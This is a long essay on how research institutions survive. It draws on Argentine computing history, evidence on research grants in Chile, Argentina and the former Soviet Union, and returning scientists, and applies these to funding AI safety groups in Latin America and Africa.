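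In 1958 the university's science faculty asked CONICET for about $400,000 to buy Argentina's first computer for research. Houssay did not support it. Rolando García, dean of the faculty and vice-president of CONICET, got the request approved with help from Braun Menéndez, according to Czemerinski and Jacovkis in *La llegada de la computación a la Universidad de Buenos Aires*.

The machine was a British Ferranti Mercury, which its users called Clementina. It began work in May 1961 at the Instituto de Cálculo, a new institute of applied mathematics. The mathematician Manuel Sadosky, the institute's main promoter, took over as director at the end of October, according to the faculty's history bulletin, La Ménsula. The university had no programmers, so CONICET invited Cicely Popplewell of the University of Manchester to teach a five-day course. About a hundred people eventually worked with Clementina,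 on problems such as the path of Halley's comet and the flow of rivers. They also did calculations for the state oil company and the railways, and the fees covered a good part of the institute's budget.

The army took power again in June 1966. On July 29 the new government, under General Juan Carlos Onganía, took control of the national universities. Califa's *29 de julio* (2026) says that most rectors refused to become mere administrators under the education ministry. Police raided the science faculty and injured many students and professors. Almost everyone at the Instituto de Cálculo resigned.

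A few technicians and programmers kept Clementina going until 1970. The faculty then had no computer of its own until 1983, but it kept teaching its computing degree, and students ran their programs on machines elsewhere in the university. Czemerinski and Jacovkis argue that the raid hurt computing more than any other science because it was the newest and had the fewest people. The comparison with physiology supports them. Houssay had been training successors for 24 years by 1943, while the Instituto de Cálculo was five years old in 1966. The institute's work also depended on one machine with thousands of valves and its own generator, which nobody could have moved to a private house.

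The institute's people and their contacts outlasted it. Noemí García graduated in 1966, spent the next few years in the United States programming a system to detect heart risk, and came home in the 1970s to work on advanced projects, according to Argentina.gob.ar. Sadosky and Rebeca Guber, the institute's technical secretary, set up a consultancy and later lived in Venezuela. When democracy returned to Argentina in 1983, President Raúl Alfonsín put Sadosky in charge of science policy.

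### A regional school that lasted five years

Sadosky asked Guber to organise a computing school for all of Latin America. The Escuela Superior Latinoamericana de Informática (ESLAI) opened in April 1986 on a former country estate between Buenos Aires and La Plata. Two of the specialists who helped plan it had worked at the Instituto de Cálculo twenty years earlier. The school chose its first class of 33 from 177 applicants, eight of them from other countries (Arias, 2009, *Política Informática y Educación*). Students studied full-time on scholarships that covered their living costs, and many of the lecturers came from Europe.

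The founders knew that a change of government could close the school, so they placed it under a private foundation instead of Sadosky's department, but most of the foundation's members were politicians and experts from Alfonsín's party. The main funder was an intergovernmental computing body in Rome, and the estate was on loan from the provincial government for six years. After Carlos Menem, a Peronist, became president in July 1989, during an economic crisis, the school lost its financial support. It closed between late 1990 and early 1991. Arias also lists the new officials' ideological distrust and possible mistakes by the school's managers among the causes. The school also had little support in the universities. Guber recalled that some computer scientists thought the public universities could have used the money.

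ESLAI had a close model in the Instituto Balseiro, a school of physics and engineering in Bariloche. Like ESLAI's students, those at the Balseiro face a hard entrance exam and study full-time on scholarships. The Balseiro dates from the 1950s and has never closed. The main difference is probably who owns it. The Balseiro belongs to a national university and to the National Atomic Energy Commission, which Perón's government created in 1950 and which kept its purpose after he fell from power. Governments that agreed on little else wanted a nuclear programme, and the programme needed physicists. ESLAI was legally separate from the government but relied on one administration for its money and political support.

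ESLAI left graduates, about 25 of whom the president once received at the presidential palace, according to SADIO, the Argentine computing society. After the school closed, Jorge Aguirre led the creation of computing degrees at the National University of Río Cuarto, as he recounts in *Ha muerto la Escuela, ¡viva la Escuela!* ("The school is dead, long live the school!"). Those degrees belonged to an ordinary public university, which was much harder to close than ESLAI.

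### The missing AI safety laboratory

The Brazilian researcher who mapped Latin American AI safety in 2026 found no university laboratory with faculty posts and computing power devoted to technical safety. The region has strong groups in machine learning and natural language processing, but its safety research came mainly from hackathons, workshop papers and projects to build test sets, none of which had a permanent institutional base.

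That still appears to be true in December 2026, although some salaried researchers in the region do work on safety problems. CONICET lists a doctoral fellowship called "Building Safer AI Models through Confidence Quantification" at the computer science institute it shares with the University of Buenos Aires. Confidence quantification means estimating how likely a model's answer is to be right, so that users know when to doubt it. The supervisor, Luciana Ferrer, is on CONICET's career research staff. In Brazil, a centre at the Federal University of Goiás has built a large safety test in Portuguese and English. A laboratory would need several such people in one place, with safety as their main subject and students who could later replace them.

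The institute in Buenos Aires is the obvious place to start. It belongs to Sadosky's old faculty and to CONICET, the council Houssay founded, and AISAR's organisers planned to pair their scholars with its researchers. If two or three of its permanent staff made safety their main subject, the region would have a small laboratory without needing to fund new salaries. But President Javier Milei's government has cut science spending sharply since it took office in December 2023, and a laboratory that relied only on CONICET would suffer the same cuts. Houssay's group got through 1943 because it could find a second source of money quickly.

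Being based at a university is not enough to sustain a programme without permanent posts. The AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a private university in Mexico City, was one of the region's two best-known AI safety programmes, but it has closed.

### Who pays the organisers

Volunteers run most of the region's safety groups. BAISH, the Buenos Aires group, says its grants cover only day-to-day costs and prohibit spending on salaries. It recently hired a part-time operations lead and some community managers, paying them with money its directors donated. It says its main limits are shortages of time and senior people.

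At Houssay's private institute, foreign supporters similarly supplied equipment and journals, while Argentine donors paid for the rest. BAISH also has foreign support, but its own directors cover the rest. Rules against funding salaries are defensible, since a funder that pays a group's salaries can end the group by leaving. But unless another employer pays those salaries, the work is left to people who can afford to do it unpaid, and they tend to stop when they graduate, have children or get a demanding job.

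BAISH estimates the combined cost of a full-time community lead and a half-time operations lead at $27,000 for six months. It also lists a $27,000 grant from a funder called grantmaking.ai, which would cover both posts for that period if it is meant for them.

The organiser of the Bogotá hackathon came to a similar conclusion. The event was cheap and had far more applicants than places, so the limit was the organiser's time rather than money or talent. All the outreach and follow-up had to fit around a full-time job. Participants wanted to continue after the weekend, and the organiser held a reunion and met people one to one, but wrote that a part-time volunteer was not enough to keep the work going. This account calls for some caution because the organiser was asking for a salary when writing it. Time and money are also not really separate limits here, because a salary would free up the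 time, and the organiser could raise money for food and a house but not for a salary.

A permanent post is expensive for these groups, though cheap by the hubs' standards. At BAISH's rate of $3,000 a month, one senior person costs $36,000 a year before payroll taxes. The $77,000 that paid for AISAR would cover that salary for about two years. Five researchers on the same pay would cost $180,000 a year, excluding computing costs. An endowment that yields 4% a year would need $900,000 to pay one salary indefinitely.

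### Nairobi and Cape Town

African groups have the same problem. An organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, estimates that at most ten people do AI safety work on the continent, most of them alongside other jobs. That number is probably too low, since several groups are active, but organisers in Buenos Aires and Bogotá also report people doing this work alongside other jobs.

The ILINA Program in Nairobi and the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town have taken different approaches to becoming permanent. ILINA, founded by the Kenyan lawyer Cecil Abungu, trains African researchers and works largely on AI governance. It is independent, so it can choose its subjects and hire quickly, but it has to raise the money for every post. The Cape Town hub is part of an old university that awards doctorates and employs its professors whether or not the hub has a grant. If the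 hub's funding ended, the professors could keep their jobs and seek new funding later. However, universities hire more slowly, and their departments may value publications in established fields more than safety tests.

The Cape Town hub resembles Houssay's institute in Argentina before 1943, and ILINA resembles the private one he opened afterwards, but without a Nobel laureate to attract donors. Cape Town may have the better chance of lasting, because it already has posts and doctoral students. The city also has a separate training group, AI Safety South Africa, which ran the 2026 fellowship. Neither the hub nor ILINA has yet faced a hostile government or lost a main funder, so this prediction is a guess from older cases.

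### Whether there is time

CONICET opened in 1958, 39 years after Houssay won his chair. Some forecasters expect that within a few years we will have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If they are right, a laboratory that needs decades to become secure looks like a poor use of money.

Forecasts of when AI will surpass human experts differ widely. "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, gives its authors' unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", published by the Forecasting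 Research Institute in June 2026, asked a panel when AI would outdo 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap. The panel's question is demanding because it covers every such occupation, but it sets a lower standard of skill than "top experts". The panel also answered in April and May, before a summer and autumn of fast progress, so its dates may already be too late. The AI Futures Project used newer evidence, but it relies mainly on an estimate that AI is speeding up research at one laboratory, which is a narrow basis for a forecast about virtually all tasks. The earlier dates deserve serious weight, but someone planning a laboratory should not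 treat them as settled.

A student who starts a doctorate in Buenos Aires in March 2027 will finish in about 2032. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will probably be doing most of the research by then, and the doctorate will have come too late to add much. If the panel's medians are right, the student will have 15 to 18 working years before AI reaches the panel's milestone. The time objection is therefore strong against new doctoral programmes and weaker against other posts.

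Institutions can be useful long before they are secure. Houssay's private laboratory opened five months after his dismissal. The Instituto de Cálculo taught its first programming course in the month its computer began operating, and ESLAI took about two years to go from an idea to a first class. All three moved quickly because experienced people were already available. Such people are harder to find in AI safety, whose oldest Latin American groups date from about 2022.

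The forecasts mainly affect whether a donor should endow a permanent post or fund fixed-term ones. A $900,000 endowment for a single permanent salary makes sense only if human researchers will still be needed for decades. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, the same money would be better spent on paying eight people for three years. A donor could also renew fixed-term posts at an existing institute if AI takes longer than expected. At BAISH's rates, a full-time organiser costs $108,000 for three years, which would be worthwhile under either forecast.

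## Research grants and foreign philanthropy

Economists have compared scientists in Chile, Argentina and the former Soviet Union who received grants with similar scientists who did not. Grants raised output in all three places, but by very different amounts. The reasons for the differences matter to anyone now funding AI safety there, such as a donor asked for $108,000 to pay an organiser in Buenos Aires, who may doubt that sums of this size change what researchers do.

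### Chile's FONDECYT

FONDECYT, Chile's national research fund, has held yearly grant competitions since 1982. It accepts proposals in any subject and funds about 35% of them. In the 1990s it paid an average of about $50,000 per project. That average later rose to about $100,000, which was still less than a third of the norm in many rich countries.

Reviewers rank the proposals, and funding stops at the point in the ranking where the money runs out. *The Impact of National Research Funds* (Benavente, Crespi and colleagues, 2012) used this cut-off for a regression discontinuity study of 3,143 lead researchers who applied between 1988 and 1997. The study counted the papers each researcher published over the next six years in journals covered by the Science Citation Index.

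The 886 winners averaged 5.5 papers and the unsuccessful applicants 3.1. Among applicants ranked near the cut-off, a grant added about two papers. FONDECYT did not always follow the ranking, so Benavente and colleagues also ran a version of the analysis that allows for exceptions, which gave larger but less certain estimates of between three and six papers. They prefer the more cautious estimate of two. They also left out rejected applicants who won a later competition and winners who won again within six years. These exclusions removed successful people from both groups, so they could have pushed the estimate either way.

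The extra papers did not raise the average number of citations per paper. Most of the estimates were slightly negative, and all were small enough to be due to chance.

This criticism of the grants is weaker than it sounds. Two more papers with the usual number of citations still add to a researcher's total citations. The average also leaves out everyone with no indexed papers, and 52% of the winners had at least one, against 36% of the others. If a grant helps someone publish a modest first paper, the winners' average falls even though nobody's work has got worse.

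Benavente and colleagues still found the result worrying, and suggested two causes. The first was the size of the grants. A research assistant or a conference trip can produce another paper cheaply, while better papers may need a new laboratory or months of fieldwork. The second was that FONDECYT would close a project only once its leader had submitted a paper to an indexed journal, which rewards projects that are sure to yield something publishable.

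AI safety funders could easily repeat this mistake. A student with a six-month scholarship and a paper due at the end will choose a question that can be answered in six months. This may produce a respectable workshop paper, but funders who want a new method for testing dangerous models should probably give longer grants and require less output during them.

### Argentina's FONCYT

FONCYT, Argentina's equivalent fund, began work in 1997. In the 1998 and 1999 competitions it offered up to $50,000 a year for up to three years. Grants could pay for equipment, student scholarships, books and travel, but not researchers' salaries, and applicants needed a permanent income from the institution where they worked. Reviewers approved more projects than FONCYT could afford, so economists could compare funded researchers with unfunded ones whose proposals had also passed review.

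In *Money for Science* (2008), Chudnovsky, López and colleagues combined difference-in-differences with matching and found that the grants led researchers to publish more papers, and in better-regarded journals. The gains were largest for young researchers. Benavente and colleagues put the effect at about one extra paper. In *The Impact of Funding on Research Collaboration* (2010), Ubfal and Maffioli report averages for 218 funded researchers and 105 who were approved but not funded.

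| Average per researcher | Funded: before | Funded: after | Unfunded: before | Unfunded: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Journal impact | 3.13 | 4.05 | 1.49 | 1.79 |
| Co-authors within the sample | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Funded researchers' average output rose by 0.20 papers and the others' fell by 0.05, a difference of 0.25. These appear to be yearly averages. If so, the grants added about 1.25 papers per researcher over five years.

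A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent articles receive. The table appears to add up the impact factors for all of a researcher's papers, so the total rises whenever someone publishes more. The funded group's total rose three times as much as the unfunded group's, but its average per paper rose slightly less, from 1.80 to 2.09 compared with 1.39 to 1.75. These are raw averages, and a matched comparison could come out differently, but they suggest that Argentina's grants, like Chile's, mostly paid for more papers of about the same standard.

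Before the grants, the funded researchers already published more than the comparison group, and reviewers had scored their proposals higher (8.3 against 6.8). If they were also already improving faster, the comparison overstates the grants' effect.

Most of the difference in co-author numbers arose because unfunded researchers lost some of their co-authors. The grants may have done more to hold existing teams together than to create new ones. Ubfal and Maffioli could count only co-authors among the 768 Argentine researchers in their database, so collaborators abroad are missing.

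### Soros's grants to Soviet scientists

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, public money for its scientists nearly disappeared. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised them $100 million. His foundation offered $500, about a year's salary at the time, to basic scientists who had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988. It checked little besides publications, income and time spent abroad, and began paying four months after announcing the scheme.

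The hasty rule made a good experiment possible. Suppose two physicists have each published three recent papers. The earliest of the three appeared in 1988 for one physicist and in 1987 for the other, so only the first physicist qualifies. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compared scientists on either side of this cutoff.

Because many eligible scientists never applied and the surviving records are imperfect, 26% of those just inside the line appear to have had a grant, against 11% of those just outside. Between 1998 and 2002, 55.4% of the first group were still publishing, against 49.5% of the second. If the grants caused all of this 5.9-point difference, each grant raised a scientist's chance of staying in science by about 40 percentage points (5.9 divided by 0.148, the difference in the share with grants). Ganguli's full analysis, which includes scientists from more years, gives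 the same figure.

The same method gives an estimate of 4.8 extra papers per grant between 1994 and 2002. Scientists who just missed the cutoff published an average of 3.5 papers over the same period. Each extra paper cost about $100 in grant money, compared with about $25,000 in Chile.

The Soviet evidence is convincing about the direction of the grants' effect but less so about its size, because dividing by 0.148 multiplies any error by nearly seven. A small difference between the groups unrelated to the money would look like a large effect of the grants. Ganguli also ran a difference-in-differences analysis that did not scale up for people who never applied, and found that eligible scientists published about 20% more a year.

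### Why a small grant can matter more

American medical researchers who fail to win a grant from the National Institutes of Health can often find money elsewhere, so a study that compares winners with losers is largely comparing one grant with the next best. Benavente and colleagues cite an estimate of about one extra paper from these grants, which were much larger than Chile's. In Chile, FONDECYT was practically the only national source of research money. For a chemist in a provincial Russian city in 1993, the alternative to a Soros grant was often to leave science.

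Ganguli (2017) concludes that extra money has high returns where funding is low relative to the number of skilled people. This fits the pattern within the Soviet Union, where grants kept scientists outside Moscow in research but had no such effect in the capital, which had more well-paid jobs and other funders.

AI safety in Argentina meets this condition only in part. The country has many trained computer scientists and very little money for safety research. But a machine-learning researcher in Buenos Aires has alternatives, as scientists in Moscow did, and can often work remotely for a foreign company. A few thousand dollars will not keep that person in research. It could make a real difference to someone who already has a university salary and no research budget, or to a student who can live on AISAR's $600 a month.

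A funder today could not expect to pay only $100 per paper either. The Soviet state had already spent decades training the scientists Soros supported and building their laboratories, and he paid only to keep that investment from going to waste. Latin America has no comparable pool of experienced AI safety researchers, so a funder there would also have to pay for some of the training, unless it recruited researchers from neighbouring fields.

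### Adding up the safety money

Open Philanthropy has provided most of the philanthropic money for AI safety in Latin America. Its largest known grants there went to Condor Camp, a summer residential programme where Brazilian students discussed existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). It recommended $301,197 for the camp in June 2023 and added $652,465 in 2024. Good Ventures lists the third known grant, $77,000 for AISAR.

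These three grants total $1,030,662, which is a minimum because there may be others. That total already exceeds the $800,000 that the Brazilian researcher who mapped the region estimated in June 2026, though the researcher said that figure was approximate. Part of the gap could also come from how the field is defined, because Condor Camp covered other existential risks besides AI.

Condor Camp, which has closed, received 93% of the total, and the scholarship that is still running received 7%. Smaller sums from other sources, such as the $27,000 that BAISH lists from grantmaking.ai, do not change these proportions much.

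Ignoring inflation, the three grants together would have paid for about nine average FONCYT projects of the late 1990s. FONCYT funded at least 218 projects in two years. Foreign philanthropy has therefore been very small by the standards of an ordinary science council, and it is too early to conclude from these grants that AI safety research cannot become established in the region.

### The collapse of FTX

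FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. FTX's charitable arm had funded AI safety, among other causes, and its grants stopped almost immediately.

The damage spread beyond the groups that FTX had funded. According to someone who worked on Condor Camp, other funders became slower and more cautious for a while, and experimental projects, including many in poorer countries, suffered most. By the time new money arrived months later, some organisers had moved on, often because they had families to support and could not wait. Professors in Brazil, India and Mexico also warned students that work on AI safety was like a doomsday cult. This account draws on conversations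 with dozens of organisers, but nobody seems to have counted how many projects closed.

Groups with one funder are usually advised to find a second, which helps most if the two are unlikely to withdraw at the same time. If, for illustration, each funder has a 20% chance of withdrawing each year and nobody replaces it, a group with one funder has a 33% chance of still having money after five years. With two funders, either of which could keep the group open, the chance rises to 55%, assuming that they decide independently. AI safety's funders did not decide independently after FTX collapsed, since many of them knew each other and worried about the same scandal. A grant from a Brazilian bank or a state research council would have protected an organisation better than a grant from a second Californian funder.

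### Why two programmes closed

FTX's bankruptcy may have delayed Condor Camp's plans, but it did not directly cause the camp to close. The camp received its first known Open Philanthropy grant seven months after the bankruptcy and a much larger one the following year.

Neither Condor Camp nor the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City appears to have publicly explained why it closed. In each case, a funder may have declined to renew a grant, or the organisers may have taken other jobs or decided the programme was not working well enough. The two may have closed for different reasons.

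Anyone asked to pay for a successor should find out why the first programme ended, because the remedy depends on the reason. If the funder lost interest, a second funder would help. If the organisers left because the work was badly paid or insecure, a salary guaranteed for several years would be better. If they concluded that a residential camp was a poor way to find researchers, neither would help, and the new programme should not copy the old one. Former staff could answer the question in an afternoon of phone calls, and it would be useful if they published the answer.

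### Public money as an alternative

The main science councils of Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico fund AI research, but none has an identifiable budget line for AI safety. Safety researchers can still apply for ordinary computer science grants. Chile's FONDECYT accepts proposals on any subject, and Argentina's CONICET already funds a doctoral fellowship on safer AI models.

The entry conditions are a bigger problem for the people who do this work now. In the competitions that Benavente and colleagues studied, FONDECYT based 40% of a proposal's score on the research team's past record, though it has run a separate competition for young researchers since 2006. FONCYT required a permanent income from an institution. Volunteers at BAISH would not meet this requirement unless they also had a university post, however good their proposal.

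Research grants have become much scarcer in Argentina. *Radiografía del CONICET en tiempos de Milei* (Crucianelli, 2026) reports that CONICET, the national research council, had 3,179 research projects under way in December 2022 and 480 at the end of 2025, a fall of 85%. Part of the fall may have come before Javier Milei took office in December 2023.

The 2027 budget of the agency that runs FONCYT is about the same in pesos as in 2023, a loss of about 80% after inflation, according to Jorge Aliaga, a member of CONICET's board. Abel (2026), in *Presupuesto*, quotes Aliaga as saying that the agency also cancelled the projects from its 2022 competition. That competition was part of the same series of grants that Chudnovsky and colleagues found effective. Aliaga expects that restarting the competitions would take at least a year, even if a new science secretary wanted to do so.

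Estimates of the total cut to Argentina's science budget vary. El Diario Paraná's *La ciencia argentina en caída libre* (2026) gives a fall of 46.5% over three years. Abel gives 37.7% for Milei's whole time in office, including the budget proposed for 2027. The difference probably comes from what each calculation counts as science and how it adjusts for inflation.

CONICET has cut people much less than projects. Its total staff fell by 11% between August 2023 and August 2026. A more detailed breakdown exists for the two years to December 2025:

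| CONICET staff | December 2023 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career researchers | 12,176 | 11,887 | −2% |
| Support staff | 3,036 | 2,779 | −8% |
| Administrators | 1,592 | 1,333 | −16% |
| Fellows (by subtraction) | 10,905 | 9,638 | −12% |

Most established researchers have kept their posts, but their pay has lost about 40% of its value. Early-career researchers have done worse. Debat, who heads an Argentine laboratory, writes in the opinion article *El desfinanciamiento de la investigación pública en Argentina frente al escenario global* that CONICET has halted its yearly intake of career researchers. Hundreds of people who won posts in 2022 and 2023 have not been able to start them, and about 379 postdoctoral fellows were due to lose their fellowships on August 1, 2026.

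Debat also describes cuts in Chile, Colombia and Mexico, under governments of both the left and the right, so research funding is not obviously safer in neighbouring countries. São Paulo's research foundation, FAPESP, is better protected than most because the state constitution assigns it 1% of state tax revenue. A safety group with a choice of countries might reasonably prefer São Paulo for that reason alone.

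### What each kind of money can sustain

Short project grants help people who already have a salary do more work. FONCYT's rules were meant for such people, and so, in effect, were FONDECYT's. The grants do little for a group whose members earn nothing from research, because the work stops when the grant ends. A grant that covers only BAISH's running costs is like a project grant to people without the salaries that make such grants effective.

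Salary support can keep people in research, as the Soros grants did. Recipients promised to spend most of the year on research, but the foundation could hardly enforce this, and many used the money to live on. Paraguay has paid researchers directly for years, before they produce results, and *The impact of ex-ante subsidies to researchers on researchers' productivity* finds some positive effects. But salary support has to compete with other employers. It worked in the Russian provinces because $500 was a year's pay there. To have the same effect in Argentina today, a funder would need to offer a researcher a full salary, and probably promise it for several years.

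An endowment is the longest-lasting form of funding and the most expensive. The $953,662 that went to Condor Camp would have been just enough to endow one senior organiser's post at BAISH's rates, so that the post would survive if a funder withdrew. But it would have supported one person instead of a camp for many students, and it would have tied up nearly all the region's known AI safety funding.

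With matched funding, a foundation pays part of the cost on condition that a public body pays the rest, which can be a researcher's salary. Rockefeller funding for Argentine physiology worked roughly this way, since the university already paid Houssay. Matched funding would suit CONICET now because the council has thousands of salaried researchers and almost no project money, while foreign foundations have project money but are reluctant to pay salaries. Ganguli found high returns in a similar situation, and the researchers most likely to leave for industry have often already gone.

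Matching also has risks. A strict rule that the foundation pays only while the government does would penalize researchers for a budget cut they did not cause. A looser rule might encourage a finance ministry to cut further, expecting foreign funders to make up the difference. Researchers may also relabel existing work as safety research, or drop a better question to suit the funder.

A foundation could try this cheaply with the winners of the cancelled 2022 competition. Argentine reviewers have already ranked their proposals, and the winners have laboratories and some kind of salary. The foundation could offer $20,000 a year for three years to winners in computer science who would like to work on testing or controlling AI systems. Ten such grants would cost $600,000, less than Condor Camp's second grant. If more than ten people qualified, the foundation could choose by lottery and, five years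 later, compare what those who were funded and those who weren't had found and how much they had published.

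## Emigration, return and diaspora networks

A researcher in Buenos Aires who cannot get a post or a grant at home can look for one abroad. Economists have argued for decades about whether such emigration harms the home country. Those who call it a brain drain say that the country loses the emigrants' teaching and ideas, as well as the public money spent on their education. Others reply that emigrants send back money, knowledge and introductions, and that the chance of a job abroad leads more young people to train.

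### What a country loses

*Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews the studies that best separate cause from coincidence, and concludes that the chance to emigrate often increases the number of skilled people at home. Its clearest example is nursing in the Philippines. After the United States offered more visas to foreign nurses in the early 2000s, private colleges in the Philippines quickly added nursing courses, so about nine new nurses qualified there for each one who left.

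AI safety in Latin America is unlikely to work the same way. AISAR, the Buenos Aires research scholarship, has 15 places, and the field had about 1,100 jobs worldwide in 2025. Few students will retrain for such a small job market, and many who want to would struggle to find a training place.

The evidence on research is more mixed. Batista and colleagues cite a study in which patent applications in European countries rose by 0.64% over two years for every 1% increase in emigrants. They also cite a study which found that after the European Union expanded, researchers with foreign contacts left the new member states, and those countries' cross-border collaborations fell. A review by Lyons (2025), *RCT Ideas for Science in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, describes a similar problem in India. Inventors there cited the patents of Indian emigrants more than those of foreigners, but they learned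 even more from people living in India, so emigration probably reduced invention overall.

The damage from losing researchers can take years to appear. When Nazi Germany dismissed its Jewish scientists, the colleagues who stayed kept publishing at the same rate, but their universities did worse in the long run. *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2013) attributes this finding to the economist Fabian Waldinger. A likely reason is that the dismissed scientists would have trained and attracted the next generation, as would the computer scientists who left the University of Buenos Aires in 1966.

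Most of this research concerns countries and professions with thousands of skilled people, but BAISH depends on 16 volunteers. If its two most experienced organisers took jobs in London in the same month, its courses might stop, leaving no group for them to help from abroad.

### The AIDS training programme for African scientists

Looking at the colleagues who stayed at home shows more about what a country gained from returnees' time abroad than counting the returnees' own papers does. Akbaritabar, Castro Torres and Zagheni (2026), in *Internationally mobile researchers contribute to scientific production far beyond their share*, found that people who have moved between countries write 14–15% of the papers in poorer economies, well above their share of researchers. But they may already have been more productive before they moved.

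Two studies have done this for the AIDS International Training and Research Program (AITRP). The Fogarty International Center, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), started the programme in 1988 to build up research in countries with severe AIDS epidemics. American universities competed for grants of about $500,000 a year to train researchers from poorer countries, mostly through master's degrees and doctorates in the United States.

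In *Return on Returns*, Fry and Ganguli (2023) traced 426 African researchers who took the long courses between 1988 and 2014. Of these, 244 (57%) went home and kept publishing, 170 of them in Kenya, Uganda and Zambia. Not all of the other 182 emigrated. A 2002 Fogarty survey found that more than 80% of trainees had gone home, and some of them worked for governments or international bodies, where people publish less.

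Fry and Ganguli then identified 2,519 colleagues who already worked on HIV or related diseases, such as tuberculosis and malaria, at the institutions of 179 returnees. They compared the change in these colleagues' output after the returnee arrived with the change among 33,016 scientists in the same fields at African institutions that had no returnee. They matched the two groups on career length and earlier output. As a check, they also compared the 2,519 with 2,981 scientists at the same institutions who worked on other subjects, such as heart disease.

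| Colleagues' output per year | Average | Change against similar scientists elsewhere | Change against scientists in other subjects at the same institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 0.73 | +5.3% | +15.3% |
| Papers on HIV | 0.23 | +8.7% | +10.8% |
| Papers with a foreign co-author | 0.38 | +8.6% | +15.3% |
| Papers without a foreign co-author | 0.35 | no clear change | +1.9% |
| Chance of being last author on a paper | 9.8% | no clear change | +1.3 points |

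The comparison with scientists elsewhere is more cautious, because money for HIV research in Africa grew fast in the 2000s and would have helped HIV researchers pull ahead of heart researchers even if nobody had come home. The 5.3% estimate is still uncertain, with a plausible range of about 0.6% to 10%. Fry and Ganguli also report a rise of almost 30% when they weight papers by the standing of the journal. That figure is less reliable, because their formula gives great weight to a scientist who goes from no papers in a year to one.

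An increase of 5.3% is about 0.04 papers a year for each colleague. The average returnee had 14 such colleagues, so together they published about 2.7 more papers over five years.

Only 1% of the colleagues ever wrote a paper with the returnee, and leaving those papers out barely lowers the estimate, from 5.3% to 5.1%. Fry and Ganguli infer that returnees mainly introduced their colleagues to scientists in America. The grant figures fit this explanation. A colleague's chance of holding a new NIH grant in any year rose by 0.15 percentage points, or about four more grant holders a year among the 2,519 colleagues. Grants from the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation, rose by less.

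Another possible explanation is that the American universities that trained the returnees were already running projects at the same African institutions, and that those projects would have grown anyway. Colleagues' output rose within about a year of the return, which is quick for an introduction to lead to a published paper, though Fry and Ganguli suggest that African researchers often join a project near its end. Output in the two groups had followed similar trends before the return, which is evidence against the alternative explanation but doesn't rule it out.

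The other study, *Bridging the Gap* (Fry, 2023), supports the idea that introductions matter, because the colleagues who gained were those with no earlier connection to scientists at the world's top institutions. In Shidler College of Business' *Researcher Spotlight* (2022), Fry describes visiting more than 15 departments in seven African countries for this work. Colleagues who had already met Americans through conferences or joint projects benefited less. Batista and colleagues give the average gain in Fry's study as 12%, more than twice the later estimate, probably because the two studies used different samples.

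The returnees' colleagues joined more international teams, but they did not become last author more often than similar scientists elsewhere. In medical research the last author is usually the person who leads the project and raises the money, so the colleagues do not seem to have led more research. This is an important limit for anyone who wants independent expertise, though five years may be too short for a junior scientist to become a project leader.

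Citations in African policy documents did not rise either, while citations in World Health Organization documents did. The African result is weak evidence because there were so few citations to measure. The average was about one a year for every 1,700 scientists, which suggests that the database covered very few African policy documents.

### The cost per paper

Returnees published an average of six papers in their first five years at home, or 8.7 including the 2.7 extra papers by colleagues. The American organisers put the cost of training at about $80,000 per returnee, which Fry and Ganguli divide by 8.7 to get a cost of $9,195 per paper.

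This estimate is probably too low. If all 426 trainees cost $80,000 each, the programme spent about $140,000 for each of the 244 who went home and kept publishing, or about $16,000 per paper. Some of them would have written papers even without an American degree. Counting only the 2.7 extra papers by each returnee's colleagues raises the cost to about $52,000 per paper. The 2.7 may itself be too high, since a paper by two colleagues counts twice. On the other hand, these calculations leave out the useful work some trainees did in a health ministry.

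Fry and Ganguli compare their figure with an estimate of $1.7 million per paper in the United States, and tentatively conclude that the programme was very good value. The American figure comes from research on NIH grants, where unsuccessful applicants can usually find other money, so each grant produces very few extra papers and the cost of each one is very high. The African figure counts everything the returnees wrote, not just the extra papers. Chile's research grants are a better comparison. They produced extra papers for about $25,000 each, which is within the range for AITRP. Training people abroad therefore looks like reasonable value, but not 180 times better than research grants.

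### Where a new connection helps most

The same pattern appears in China, where the Thousand Talents programme has paid scientists to come home since 2008. Fry and Ganguli report Ganguli and Zheng Wang's finding that colleagues of the returnees published more papers with foreign co-authors, but only at lower-ranked institutions. Most higher-ranked institutions already had connections abroad.

SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a newer brief from a Stanford research centre, reports wider benefits in elite Chinese science. When scientists wrote a paper with a returnee, the quality of their work, measured by citations, rose by about 8% that year and 15% after three years, even for those who already had foreign co-authors. Among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee, each additional returnee at a typical institution was associated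 with a 17% gain, though this may partly reflect improving universities attracting both returnees and good local staff. The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics, with little or no effect in the life sciences.

Fry and Furman (2025), in *Migration and Global Network Formation*, studied 64 women from Africa and Asia who won fellowships to do doctoral research in another developing country. The women's colleagues at home formed 3.3% more new co-author relationships with researchers in the host country than the colleagues of unsuccessful applicants did, or about one extra co-author for every 18 colleagues over six years. The effect was much larger when both countries had high gender equality, perhaps because women there had more opportunity and standing to make introductions. However, only about seven of the 64 came from such countries, so this result depends on very few people.

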